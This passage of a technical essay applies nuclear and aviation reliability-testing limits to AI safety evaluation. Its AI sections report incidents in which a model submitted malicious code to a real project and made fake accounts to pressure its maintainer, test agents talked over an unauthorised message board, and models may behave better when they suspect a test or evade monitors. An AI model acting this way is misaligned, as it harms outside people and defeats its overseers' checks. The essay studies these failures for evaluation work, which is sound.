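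Statistical testing can belong to either leg. Extra strength in one leg may reduce what inspectors expect of the other, but both must be sound. If the independent team finds many faults, the operator must correct them, look for similar errors elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent checks. This requirement in effect makes a rule of Hoare's idea that tests check the methods used to produce a program.

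ONR sorts systems into three classes by their importance to safety. Each class has its own limit and requires the development techniques that IEC 61508 sets out for a particular safety integrity level (SIL).

| Class | Techniques expected | Claim that inspectors initially expect | Lowest pfd with strong enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ |
| 3 | SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² |

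These claims need 95 to 99 percent confidence. For calculations of the whole plant's risk, ONR accepts best estimates at 50 percent confidence, and supporting a pfd of 10⁻⁴ at that level takes only about 7,000 failure-free tests. Looser claims need fewer tests. When engineers replaced a control system at the Dungeness B power station, 395 statistical tests without a failure gave them 98 percent confidence in a pfd of 10⁻².

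ONR tells its inspectors to be wary of attempts to get around the cap by combining small claims. Three minor control systems, each with a pfd of 10⁻¹, would reduce a risk a thousandfold if they failed independently, but the same software fault might affect all three. Together, such systems should normally get credit for a pfd no better than about 10⁻¹.

ONR's limit of 10⁻⁴ is a judgement about current techniques and the complexity of computer-based systems, not the result of a formula. Littlewood and Strigini's objection to universal limits applies to it, since a program of a few lines could pass millions of realistic tests and still be subject to the limit. But a general limit saves inspectors from refuting every optimistic claim separately, and an operator who needs a lower figure can usually get it by adding another system.

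### Sizewell B

The approach had its first big test at Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor in Suffolk that began operating in 1995. Under the plan described in Hansard (1989), the record of the British Parliament, a computer-based primary system would protect the reactor against all faults, and a secondary system without computers would cover only the more likely ones. This makes sense because only the more likely faults need both systems.

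The two systems together had to achieve a pfd of 10⁻⁷ (typically 10⁻³ for the primary and 10⁻⁴ for the secondary). Each had four channels and acted if any two signalled for action. This protects well against broken parts, but all four primary channels could share a software fault.

The primary system ran about 100,000 lines of code, according to Littlewood. Hoare's crude estimate would put 100 to 1,000 faults in a program of that size, so nobody could plausibly call it perfect. In 1991 the government told Parliament that the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, ONR's predecessor, would not let the operator use the software without an acceptable safety case. According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the inspectorate wanted excellence of production, an independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing from prototype to production.

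The operator, Nuclear Electric, therefore had three main kinds of evidence.

1. **The supplier's process.** Reviewers examined how Westinghouse had developed the software.
2. **Static analysis.** Analysts used a tool called MALPAS to work out what the code does without running it, and compared the result with the specification. Littlewood calls this the largest exercise of its type ever attempted, but some of the more complex code defied analysis. As the title of Ward (1993), *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System*, indicates, the analysts were working on code that already existed.
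3. **Dynamic testing.** Tooley and Stokes (1992), in *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]*, describe a plan to run tests on a representative set of the real equipment, using a test harness from Rolls-Royce and Associates. The testing was intensive, but the tests did not follow the operational profile, so they could not support a failure probability directly.

The original requirement for the primary system was a pfd of 10⁻⁴. Littlewood reports that the experts agreed that the evidence supported 10⁻³ but not 10⁻⁴. They reached this view informally because nobody had an accepted way to combine a good development record, an incomplete analysis and unrepresentative tests into one number. Nuclear Electric then re-examined the safety case for the whole plant, and 10⁻³ turned out to be enough.

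One could see this as a success, because the experts refused to overstate what they knew and the plant had enough other protection to compensate. A sceptic could reply that the requirement was relaxed when the evidence fell short. Which view is right depends on whether the re-examination found a real safety margin or just used less cautious assumptions, and Littlewood gives no details of it.

Engineers ran a statistical test after the plant had its licence, but accounts of its size differ. Littlewood seems to put it at 46,000 demands, since he mentions the test right after explaining that a claim of 10⁻⁴ requires that many without failure. Bishop and Povyakalo give 5,000. Either number is enough to support the reduced claim at 99 percent confidence, but only 46,000 is enough to support the original claim of 10⁻⁴.

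The combined figure of 10⁻⁷ comes from multiplying the two systems' figures, and no test supported it. The justification for treating the systems as independent was that the secondary one was simple and used only hardware. This is a much better reason to expect independence than two teams writing separate programs, but it is still an argument rather than a measurement. On Littlewood and Rushby's more cautious reasoning, to support the combined figure an assessor would need to be 99.99 percent confident that the secondary system had no design faults.

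### When two legs share an assumption

Asking for two legs is a sensible precaution, because one may be right where the other is wrong. But both can be wrong at once, just as a program and its backup can fail together.

Suppose each leg has a 10 percent chance of being misleading. If those chances were independent, both legs would be misleading only 1 percent of the time. Now suppose half of each leg's 10 percent comes from a possible mistake in the specification. Such a mistake would affect both legs, because static analysis would compare the code with the wrong specification and the oracle would use the same specification to mark the tests. The chance that both legs are misleading is then about 5.3 percent, so adding the second leg only about halves the chance of being misled.

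In 2007 Littlewood and Wright used a mathematical model to study a safety argument that combined statistical testing with a proof. In one reasonably plausible example, adding the proof reduced the doubt to a third. But under other assumptions, a completely successful proof left the assessor less confident than the tests alone had.

An example with invented numbers shows how favorable evidence can lower confidence. After a successful series of tests, an assessor considers three possibilities. The assessor expects a proof to succeed more often if the specification leaves out the difficult situations, because the proof is then easier.

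| Possibility | Probability after the tests | Chance that a proof succeeds | Probability after a successful proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program meets its target | 90% | 60% | 87.4% |
| The specification omits difficult situations, and the program misses its target | 8% | 95% | 12.3% |
| The program has an ordinary fault and misses its target | 2% | 10% | 0.3% |

The proof has almost ruled out an ordinary fault, but it has also made an incomplete specification more likely, and the second effect is larger. Littlewood and Wright took no position on whether this happens when experts judge real systems. In practice, an assessor should ask what the legs of the argument have in common before giving credit for both. ONR deals with part of the problem by asking the independent team to check whether the specification is adequate.

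### Darlington

Canada's regulator faced a similar decision in the late 1980s at the Darlington station in Ontario. One of the station's two shutdown systems drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. Wassyng notes that they were the first nuclear safety systems in Canada to depend on software.

The programmers had written the software and tested it extensively before the regulator decided how to judge it. According to a presentation from Queen's University, many design documents did not exist, engineers had no agreed and measurable definition of acceptable safety-critical software, and nobody could quantify how reliable the software was. The regulator hired the computer scientist David Parnas, whose method was to write both the requirements and the code as tables and prove that the tables matched.

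Here is a made-up requirement for a shutdown signal that depends on pressure:

| Pressure | Shutdown signal |
|---|---|
| Below 95 | Off |
| From 95 to just below 100 | Same as before |
| 100 or above | On |

A reviewer can see that the rows cover every pressure and do not overlap. Suppose the table made from the code has "above 100" in the last row. The two tables then disagree only at exactly 100. Random tests might hardly ever produce that value, but a reviewer comparing the tables row by row would notice the difference. Parnas, Asmis and Madey, in *Assessment of safety-critical software in nuclear power plants*, argue that this kind of systematic comparison makes software usable in many safety-critical applications.

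Slides from the University of Limerick (2005), where Parnas was then working, give some evidence that the method finds what tests miss. After six years of careful testing, inspection of the software at an unnamed nuclear plant revealed 218 discrepancies. Only one error was found in the next 15 years of use and change. A discrepancy is not necessarily dangerous, and measuring how much safer the inspection made the plant would require a comparison with similar software that nobody had inspected.

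Inspecting finished code in this way is laborious. In the 1990s engineers redesigned the software for both shutdown systems. Lawford and Wassyng's *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems* describes how the engineers built the proofs into development instead of adding them afterwards.

Darlington's case was stronger than Sizewell B's because proof was central to it, but it was also weaker because both shutdown systems relied on software. The two programs could contain the same mistake about when to shut down the reactor, even though one system used rods and the other used liquid. In Britain, ONR now expects at least one of the systems to work without a computer if the plant needs their combined probability of failure on demand to be below 10⁻⁴.

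### The UK EPR

The UK EPR, the design under construction at Hinkley Point C in Somerset, was a harder case. Its protection needed a pfd of 10⁻⁹, and the original design depended heavily on computers for both the main protection and the backup. Two computer-based systems at the British cap would reach only 10⁻⁸, even if they failed independently.

In 2009 British inspectors objected that EDF and Areva, the designers of the EPR reactor, had claimed too much reliability for its computer-based systems and had connected those systems too closely for them to count as independent. In November the British, French and Finnish regulators jointly asked for more independence between the EPR's safety systems and its ordinary controls. EDF and Areva agreed to reduce their reliability claims for Britain and to add a backup that used no computers.

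The pfds of three systems, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻³ and 10⁻², would multiply to 10⁻⁹ without breaking the cap. But if something had a one-in-a-million chance per demand of defeating all three, the real figure would be a thousand times worse. Adding the non-computerised backup probably made the plant safer, because software was no longer a cause of failure that all the systems shared, but still no one could check the 10⁻⁹ figure.

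The share assigned to the computer-based protection software still has to be justified. Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* reports that the engineering company Atkins would analyse the software with MALPAS, and that this would be the largest proof yet completed with the tool.

### British practice in 2026

ONR is rewriting the general principles that the guide is based on. ONR (2026) published a draft for comment in July and planned to issue the final version by the end of the year. The draft refers to "programmable" rather than "computer-based" safety systems, because engineers can also put complex logic into configurable chips.

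The draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) keeps both good production and independent assessment. It also spells out the idea behind Sizewell B, that designers may use diverse systems to lower the reliability target for each if nobody can demonstrate the reliability of a single system. It warns that the chance of a common failure, rather than the number of duplicate systems, limits their combined reliability.

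The existing principles highly recommend statistical testing, but the draft principle on programmable systems does not mention it. This may not change much in practice, because ONR is moving detail out of the principles and into its guides. The guide that contains the 10⁻⁴ cap and the advice on testing is due for review in December 2026.

Much of the day-to-day work now concerns small devices that operators buy ready-made, such as pressure sensors containing software. An operator needs the manufacturer's cooperation to see the code and development records. In *COTS computer-based devices*, Rousse (2025) calls approving these products an ongoing challenge for British licensees. Kuball (2024) explains that assessors at EDF Energy judge the manufacturer's process by a method based on IEC 61508, then choose independent checks from a list that includes static analysis, earlier use and black-box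 testing.

It is still unclear how much strength in one leg can make up for weakness in the other. Adelard's *Nuclear regulations in transition* mentions a current research project on this question, which arose with Sizewell B more than thirty years earlier.

Testing is becoming easier. The University of Bristol's *New statistical testing methods enhance confidence in software for safe nuclear energy* describes a way to estimate reliability by running the software on simulated hardware, which could allow a huge number of tests to run at once. If 46 million tests became routine, the number of tests would no longer be a reason for a cap at 10⁻⁴. ONR would then have to defend the cap on other grounds, probably Littlewood and Strigini's doubts about the test harness and the oracle.

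### Why the approach suits reactors

Regulators can cap the reliability claimed for reactor protection software mainly because the protection system is rarely needed. With one demand a year, a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁷ means about 10⁻¹¹ unprotected faults per hour, a hundredth of aviation's target for a catastrophic failure condition. This figure depends on demands being rare, so the operator must also show that they are.

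The protection system's job is also fairly simple. It compares measurements with limits to determine whether to act, and engineers can build a cruder version of it without software. This means building and maintaining a second set of equipment, which may cover fewer faults than the first, as at Sizewell B.

Finally, a reactor is much safer shut down than running, so designers can arrange for many failures to cause a shutdown. This leads to some unnecessary shutdowns, which ONR treats as possible starting points for an accident, so they are a safety concern as well as an expense. A reactor that has shut down is not completely safe either, because it still produces heat that has to be removed. According to TU Dortmund's *Verlässliche Systemsoftware* (2024), Sizewell B produces about 174 megawatts of heat after a shutdown, roughly 5 percent of its full thermal power.

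A flight-control program has none of these advantages. It works throughout the flight, its task is hard to reduce to a few comparisons, and it has no safe fallback equivalent to shutting down a reactor.

ONR also limits the reliability that can be claimed for a continuously running computer system, to 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per year, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ per hour is eleven times stricter, so British nuclear rules would not allow that claim for any single flight-control system. Supporting even ONR's figure at 99 percent confidence would take 46,000 years of failure-free running, and the guide says that statistical testing does not apply to continuous systems. Nuclear inspectors therefore have to rely mainly on development assurance for these systems, as aviation regulators do.

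## Whether the statistical limits hold for AI models

Developers train a large language model on examples rather than programming its behaviour line by line, so reviewers have no readable program to trace back to requirements. Most of the evidence about how safely a model behaves therefore comes from running it. The failure-free bound treats a system as a black box, so it applies to a language model as well as to a flight computer, provided that the bound's conditions hold.

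Suppose a model handles a billion requests a day, and its developer wants fewer than one catastrophe a year on average. That is 365 billion requests a year, so the chance of a catastrophe per request must be below about 2.7 × 10⁻¹². By the rule of three, showing this at 95 percent confidence takes about 1.1 trillion tests without a failure, as many as the model's users would send in three years.

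The model's failure probability has to be so low because people use it so often, not because the target is especially strict. If the world's jets fly about 80 million hours a year, aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour allows 0.08 expected accidents a year from any one failure condition.

A trillion tests may even be affordable. If a short question costs a hundredth of a cent to run, the series would cost about $110 million, which the largest AI companies could pay. But many models now work as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser. If each test were a task costing $10, the series would cost $11 trillion.

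### What safety benchmarks can establish

Published safety tests are far smaller. Many use a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts written to draw harmful answers from a model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the failure-free bound to eight test sets. One of the best known, AdvBench, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answer to any of them, its harm rate on such prompts is below 0.57 percent at 95 percent confidence. The largest of the eight sets has 2,100 questions and lowers the bound only to 0.14 percent, about half a billion times the rate in the example above.

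The table gives Kaur's figures for the chance that a model with a given harm rate gets through a test with no harmful answers.

| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% |

Benchmarks of this size are large enough to rule out common harms. Ruling out a harm rate of 1 percent takes 299 prompts, and seven of the eight sets have at least that many. Ruling out a rate of 0.1 percent takes 2,995 prompts, more than any of the sets contains.

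Kaur argues that it would be wrong to call benchmarks worthless, and a simple calculation supports this. Suppose an assessor thinks a model is equally likely to have a harm rate of 1 percent or 0.5 percent. After 520 harmless answers, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50 percent to about 7 percent. If the two possible rates are instead 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000, the same 520 answers lower it only to 49.9 percent. In that case, a single harmful answer would be much stronger evidence, because it would double the odds of the higher rate.

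Kaur treats 100,000 prompts as the most that a benchmark could feasibly contain. With that many prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds of the higher rate if that rate is below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. The ceiling seems too low, because developers can generate and process far more text. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through roughly 481 million transcripts of its models at work. With that many independent tests, Kaur's boundary of 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ would fall to about 3 × 10⁻⁹, which is still a thousand times the rate in the example.

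### Whether the tests resemble real use

All these figures assume that testers draw their prompts from the operational profile. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, uses an image classifier that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs to show how much this matters. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94 percent, while a tester who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 percent. In Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, the classifier's accuracy would be 90.7 percent.

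Safety benchmarks are deliberately unlike ordinary use. Kaur compared two of them with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The benchmark prompts may be closer to what attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

In one respect, AI developers are better placed than the engineers who tested flight computers in the 1990s. A company that handles a billion requests a day has an excellent sample of its operational profile and can replay those requests to a new model. But this sample misses the rarest requests. Suppose one kind of request arrives once in 100 billion, or three to four times a year, and the model responds disastrously every time. Those failures alone would make the developer miss the target, yet a full day's traffic has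 only a 1 percent chance of containing such a request. Past traffic also differs from future traffic, because users change what they ask as models improve and attackers look for requests that make the model fail.

How a test is set up can matter as much as what it tests. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise, and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that this did no real-world harm.

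In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation without internet access. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. The more clarifications they added, the more often Mythos 5 said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But when they let it carry on with the task, it continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications. A benchmark of direct questions would have made this model look much better than a test of long tasks would.

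### Independent trials and a constant failure probability

Unlike an ordinary control program, a language model usually generates text partly at random, so it may answer the same prompt safely once and harmfully the next time. In the urn analogy, each ball now has its own chance of turning out black. The bound still holds, but it applies to the average of those chances.

Testers have to draw a new prompt each time, because they would learn almost nothing about other prompts by running the same one a thousand times. But if they run each prompt only once, they may miss harmful answers that it rarely produces. According to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), some prompts lead to a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more attempts.

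The failure probability also depends on how the operator sets up the model. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, ran the same prompts many times at different settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. The failure rate rose from about 5.5 percent at temperature zero to 7.6 percent at temperature one. A bound measured at one setting therefore may not hold at another.

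Benchmark prompts are seldom independent, because their writers often produce many variations on a few patterns. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ measures how strongly their results go together. With families of 25 and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then count as only about 153, and a clean result would support a bound of roughly 2 percent instead of 0.57 percent. (This is only an approximation, and Kaur recommends modelling the dependence directly.)

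Developers do not always publish enough for others to make this correction. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on its older model Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, but the report does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. Users would want to know the rate per response, because they receive individual responses.

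Agents make both conditions harder to meet. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the further Mythos 5 got into the task, the more often it claimed that the maintainer was simulated, so its chance of failing probably changes from step to step. Testers can deal with this by counting each whole task as one trial, as they would a whole flight. But separate tasks may not be independent, since METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that supposedly isolated test agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board.

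### Who judges the answers

A simple program can serve as the oracle when the task is a sum, but the judge of whether an answer is harmful is often another language model, because people cannot read millions of answers. Järviniemi and colleagues used Anthropic's Opus 5 to classify every model's behaviour, including its own. This was practical and may have worked well, but a judge can miss the same problems as the models it judges, because different models' errors are correlated.

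Anthropic's search of its transcripts shows how an oracle can miss failures. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. The scan had overlooked another set of transcripts with internet access, where the company later found a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then searched the 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

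False alarms also become a problem when failures are extremely rare. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in a million would flag about 1.1 million harmless answers in the trillion-test example. A developer who dismissed every flag without checking could miss a real failure.

A monitor's errors do the most damage when they occur just as the model misbehaves. Järviniemi and colleagues note Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident, because the model's reasoning gave a justification, though an invalid one, for what it did. More tests would not help with such a monitor.

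### New versions

The bound applies only to the version that passed the tests, and AI developers replace their leading models within months. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight recent models in 100 simulated scenarios similar to the July incident and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
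| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The rate fell by a factor of 200 between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 and rose from zero to 32 percent across three OpenAI models, so a good result for one version is poor evidence about the next. It may not even be strong evidence about the same version. Opus 5.5 made no attempt in 300 runs, which supports an upper bound of about 1 percent if the runs were independent, but they consisted of 100 scenarios run three times each.

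A deployed model is also only part of a system, which includes the operator's instructions, the model's tools and the filters that check its output. AISI switched off the filters for cyberattacks during its tests to see everything the models might do, so the rates in the table are not those of the products customers use. A change to the filters or tools could alter a product's failure rate even if the model stayed the same.

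### Whether the model behaves differently because it is being tested

Another condition, which reliability engineers hardly ever needed to state, is that the system does not behave differently because someone is testing it. Conventional software breaks this condition only if somebody writes it to do so, as happened with the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars that recognised emissions tests. A language model can pick up signs of a test from its surroundings even if no programmer intended it to.

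Järviniemi and colleagues searched the models' written reasoning for signs that they suspected a test. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a test of alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend, in only 2 percent of runs. The newer Anthropic models, which attacked much less, mentioned this possibility much more often. They may attack less because they are safer or because they are better at recognising tests. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

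The test may also overstate how often GPT-6 Astra would attack real people, because the model may have attacked only because it took the whole situation for a simulation. In 89 percent of runs, it wrote that the results from its tools were fabricated. But Mythos 5 was connected to the real internet in July when it described the maintainer as simulated, so a model's claim that nothing is real is a weak reason to dismiss what it does.

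If a model recognised only some tests, testers could allow for this if they knew how many. If it recognised nine tests in ten and behaved well in all of those, they would need ten times as many tests, and if it recognised every test, no number would be enough. Nobody knows the share for any of these models, and a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to it. A result with no failures is therefore hard to interpret. UK AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 made no spontaneous attempt to sabotage safety research in its tests. It called this encouraging but said that it could not rule out an effect of test awareness.

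More realistic tests would help, but they can be dangerous. The exercise in July had real internet access, which made it a better sample of real conditions than any simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of the 43 runs. AISI no longer gives models internet access as standard in such tests. Testers of self-driving cars face a similar choice between realism and safety.

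### Testing where failures cluster

Developers can speed up testing by running thousands of copies of a language model at once. The model's failures also tend to cluster on particular inputs. If testers know which inputs these are, they can use importance sampling to estimate a small failure probability with far fewer tests.

Suppose 1 percent of all inputs have some feature, and a model fails on 1 percent of those and on no others, so it fails on one input in 10,000. Testers could draw half their tests from inputs with the feature and the other half from all inputs. The feature would appear in 50.5 percent of the tests, and the model would fail about once in 200. Because inputs with the feature are 50.5 times as common in the tests as in real use, the testers would count each failure as 1/50.5 of a failure. The estimated failure rate would still be one in 10,000, but reaching the same precision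 would take about a fiftieth as many tests as drawing them all from the full set of inputs.

In general, if an input x has probability P(x) in use and Q(x) in testing, the estimate from N tests is

(1/N) × the sum of P(x)/Q(x) over the tests that failed.

The difficulty is choosing Q. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, chose it with the cross-entropy method. They took school maths problems and replaced the names and numbers with blanks, which gave about 100,000 versions of each problem. The method then works as follows:

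1. Draw a batch of versions, at first with every value for each blank equally likely.
2. Run the model and keep the versions it gets wrong.
3. Make the values that appear in those failures more likely in the next batch, after correcting for how often the current batch drew them.
4. Repeat this several times (ten in the experiments).
5. Mix some of the original distribution back in, so that every version can still appear, and use the result as Q.

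The failures clustered around particular numbers in the problems. In a problem about juggling balls, 82 percent of the failures of OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In a problem about making coffee, another model failed mainly when the recipe had one part water, because it then converted cups into teaspoons unnecessarily.

The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a single problem. The model answered 16 times and the majority answer counted, which removes random slips and leaves the systematic mistakes. With four answers instead of 16, the saving on the same problem almost disappeared. Across the 17 combinations of model and problem with the most answers per vote, the median saving was a factor of about 4.6 at one setting of the method, and only one saving exceeded 18.

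A factor of 156 would cut the 1.1 trillion tests in the example to about seven billion. But the third step of the method uses observed failures to update the sampling distribution, so a batch with no failures leaves it unchanged. Kim and colleagues left out combinations with too few failures for a reliable estimate, and where a million tests produced none, they could give only the ordinary bound of about 5 × 10⁻⁶ at 99 percent confidence. Their precise estimates were for failure rates of roughly one in a thousand to one in ten thousand, well above the one in 100,000 that "five nines" implies.

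A developer who had seen a model cause catastrophes, and knew which inputs triggered them, would also want to fix the problem rather than measure it more precisely. The remaining risk would then come from failures that nobody has seen, which may occur on very different inputs. Concentrating on the known cluster makes the tests slightly worse at finding those failures. In the example with the feature, only half of the tests cover all other inputs, so ruling out a failure there takes about twice as many tests as before.

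Kim and colleagues also knew the probability of every input, because they had written the templates, and they could check every answer by computer. Safety testers usually have neither advantage. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their models were small and that the method helps less when failures are spread out.

### Estimating failures that ordinary tests do not produce

Other researchers have tried to estimate probabilities too small to measure by direct sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) credits Wu and Hilton with first setting out the problem for language models. They searched for inputs that made a chosen output more likely, and extrapolated from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In 2025, others tried to forecast when rare failures would appear as use grew. Three approaches from 2026 go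 further.

The first uses another model that gives harmful answers more often. A language model assigns a probability to each word it might write next, so testers can calculate how likely it was to produce any given text. *Estimating Tail Risks* samples answers from the less safe model and weights each harmful one by its probability under the tested model divided by its probability under the less safe model. If the less safe model gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and the tested model is 10,000 times less likely to give each of those answers, a few hundred samples are enough to estimate a rate of about 10⁻⁵.

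This partly answers the objection that testers must first see the failure, because they only have to see it in the less safe model. But the two models must fail in the same ways. If the tested model has a dangerous behavior that the less safe one lacks, the estimate will probably leave it out. *Estimating Tail Risks* describes finding a suitable second model as the key challenge.

*Estimating Rare Events* instead samples from the model's internal activations, which can vary smoothly. Methods that approach a rare event in small steps are hard to apply to text because changing one word can change the meaning completely.

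*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses only the original model and requires no additional training. As the model writes many answers, the method regularly shifts effort towards the unfinished ones that seem most likely to end in the rare event. For example, if one answer in a thousand starts in a dangerous direction, and one in a thousand of those becomes harmful, direct sampling produces a harmful answer about once in a million attempts. Testers who can recognise the dangerous beginnings can instead estimate the probability of each stage separately with a few thousand samples and multiply the results.

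These methods could make it practical to estimate some failure probabilities that are far too low for a benchmark to measure. All of them need someone to specify the failure in advance and to recognise it or progress towards it. They suit estimating how often a model will give instructions for a particular weapon in reply to a known prompt, but are much less suited to finding out whether a model has some dangerous behaviour that nobody has thought of.

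Skilled human red teamers can search more widely, adapting their attacks as they learn how a model responds. Kaur calculates that if a campaign would succeed against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones, a single failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of one in a thousand. The testers must justify the 90 percent figure by trying their methods on a model known to be unsafe, which few developers report doing. A failed campaign shows mainly that the harm is hard to produce on purpose, which is useful to know but does not establish the failure rate in ordinary use.

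### How far cheaper tests move the limit

AI models change one part of the limit, which is the number of tests developers can run. By running tests in parallel, developers can already demonstrate failure rates of one in a million or lower on short tasks with a reliable oracle. Importance sampling can further reduce the number of tests needed for failures that testers know how to provoke. Butler and Finelli's test times of thousands of years don't apply in these cases.

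Cheaper tests do not make the conditions behind the bound easier to meet. Suppose a developer completes the 1.1 trillion tests without a failure, but sees a 1 percent chance that the model behaves differently outside them, and thinks that in that case it might cause a catastrophe once in a billion requests. That possibility alone adds 0.01 × 10⁻⁹, or 10⁻¹¹, to the chance of catastrophe per request, which is almost four times the target. Another trillion tests of the same kind would not lower this figure, because the model would pass them either way. If the developer's doubt proved justified, the model would cause about one catastrophe a day, and the developer would learn of the problem from users.

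## What could stand beside testing for AI systems

Engineers have never put a flight-control program into service on test results alone. They also rely on a precise specification, readable code, a disciplined process and small changes to designs that already work, and sometimes on a proof or a simple backup. AI developers can borrow some of these methods, but many depend on people having written the program and knowing why each part is there.

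### What carries over from conventional software

The rule for an airliner's ground spoilers fits in one sentence, so a reviewer can compare the code with it. Nobody can write a similar rule for recognizing a pedestrian from the pixels of a camera image, which is a large part of why engineers use machine learning for that job. The training examples take the place of a specification, but they don't define what the system should do in a case unlike any of them. General assistants are even harder to specify. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) note in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that for such systems it is difficult either to specify a correct answer or to check for one.

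Conventional specifications were never complete either. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) argues that users and designers leave a great deal unsaid, including things they do not realize they know. The 737 MAX case supports this. But gaps are much harder to see in a million training images than in written requirements, where an engineer who finds one can correct it and trace the correction into the code.

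Tracing is the next difficulty. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on a draft aviation standard, explains that people cannot directly understand a trained model's design or trace its details to the functions it should perform. Code coverage is also of little use, because the code that runs a neural network consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, and a single test image may execute nearly every line. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training produces, and running the code once is no evidence that they are right.

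Engineers also trust small changes to proven programs, because they can often work out what a change affects. But retraining an AI model can alter every weight at once. The attack rates of models from Anthropic and OpenAI show how much behaviour can change from one version to the next.

Shaw describes how, on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a flawed configuration file that caused outages on 8.5 million Windows machines. The company had validated its last code release in February and regarded the file as mere data. The accident involved conventional software, but it fits AI models rather well, because a model's weights are also data and almost everything the model does depends on them.

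Proving software correct has a partial counterpart for AI systems. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University proved properties of small neural networks for a drone collision-avoidance system, each with 300 internal units. They could do this because the inputs were a few numbers, such as distance and speed, and they could state what a safe recommendation was. Today's language models are vastly larger, and before proving that one "gives no dangerous advice", someone would have to write that phrase as a mathematical statement.

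A disciplined process and an independent backup carry over best, since neither requires anyone to understand the model's insides. Aviation is trying both.

### Aviation's draft rules for machine learning

SAE International, an American standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its main product is a draft standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. The draft extends development assurance to the "machine-learning constituent", the committee's term for one or more trained models and the data processing they need to run. The usual aircraft safety process still applies above that level.

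The first issue of the standard covers only supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers, and the model must stop learning before it enters service. Developers cannot use the standard for anything above Level C, the level for software whose failure would have a major but not a hazardous effect. The first issue does not cover information security or human factors. A later issue will cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

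SAE International and EUROCAE present the limit at Level C as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. The limit also brings the target closer to what testing can show. A major failure condition may occur up to 10⁻⁵ times per hour, and supporting that rate at 99 percent confidence takes 460,000 failure-free hours. A good simulator or a medium-sized fleet could supply those hours.

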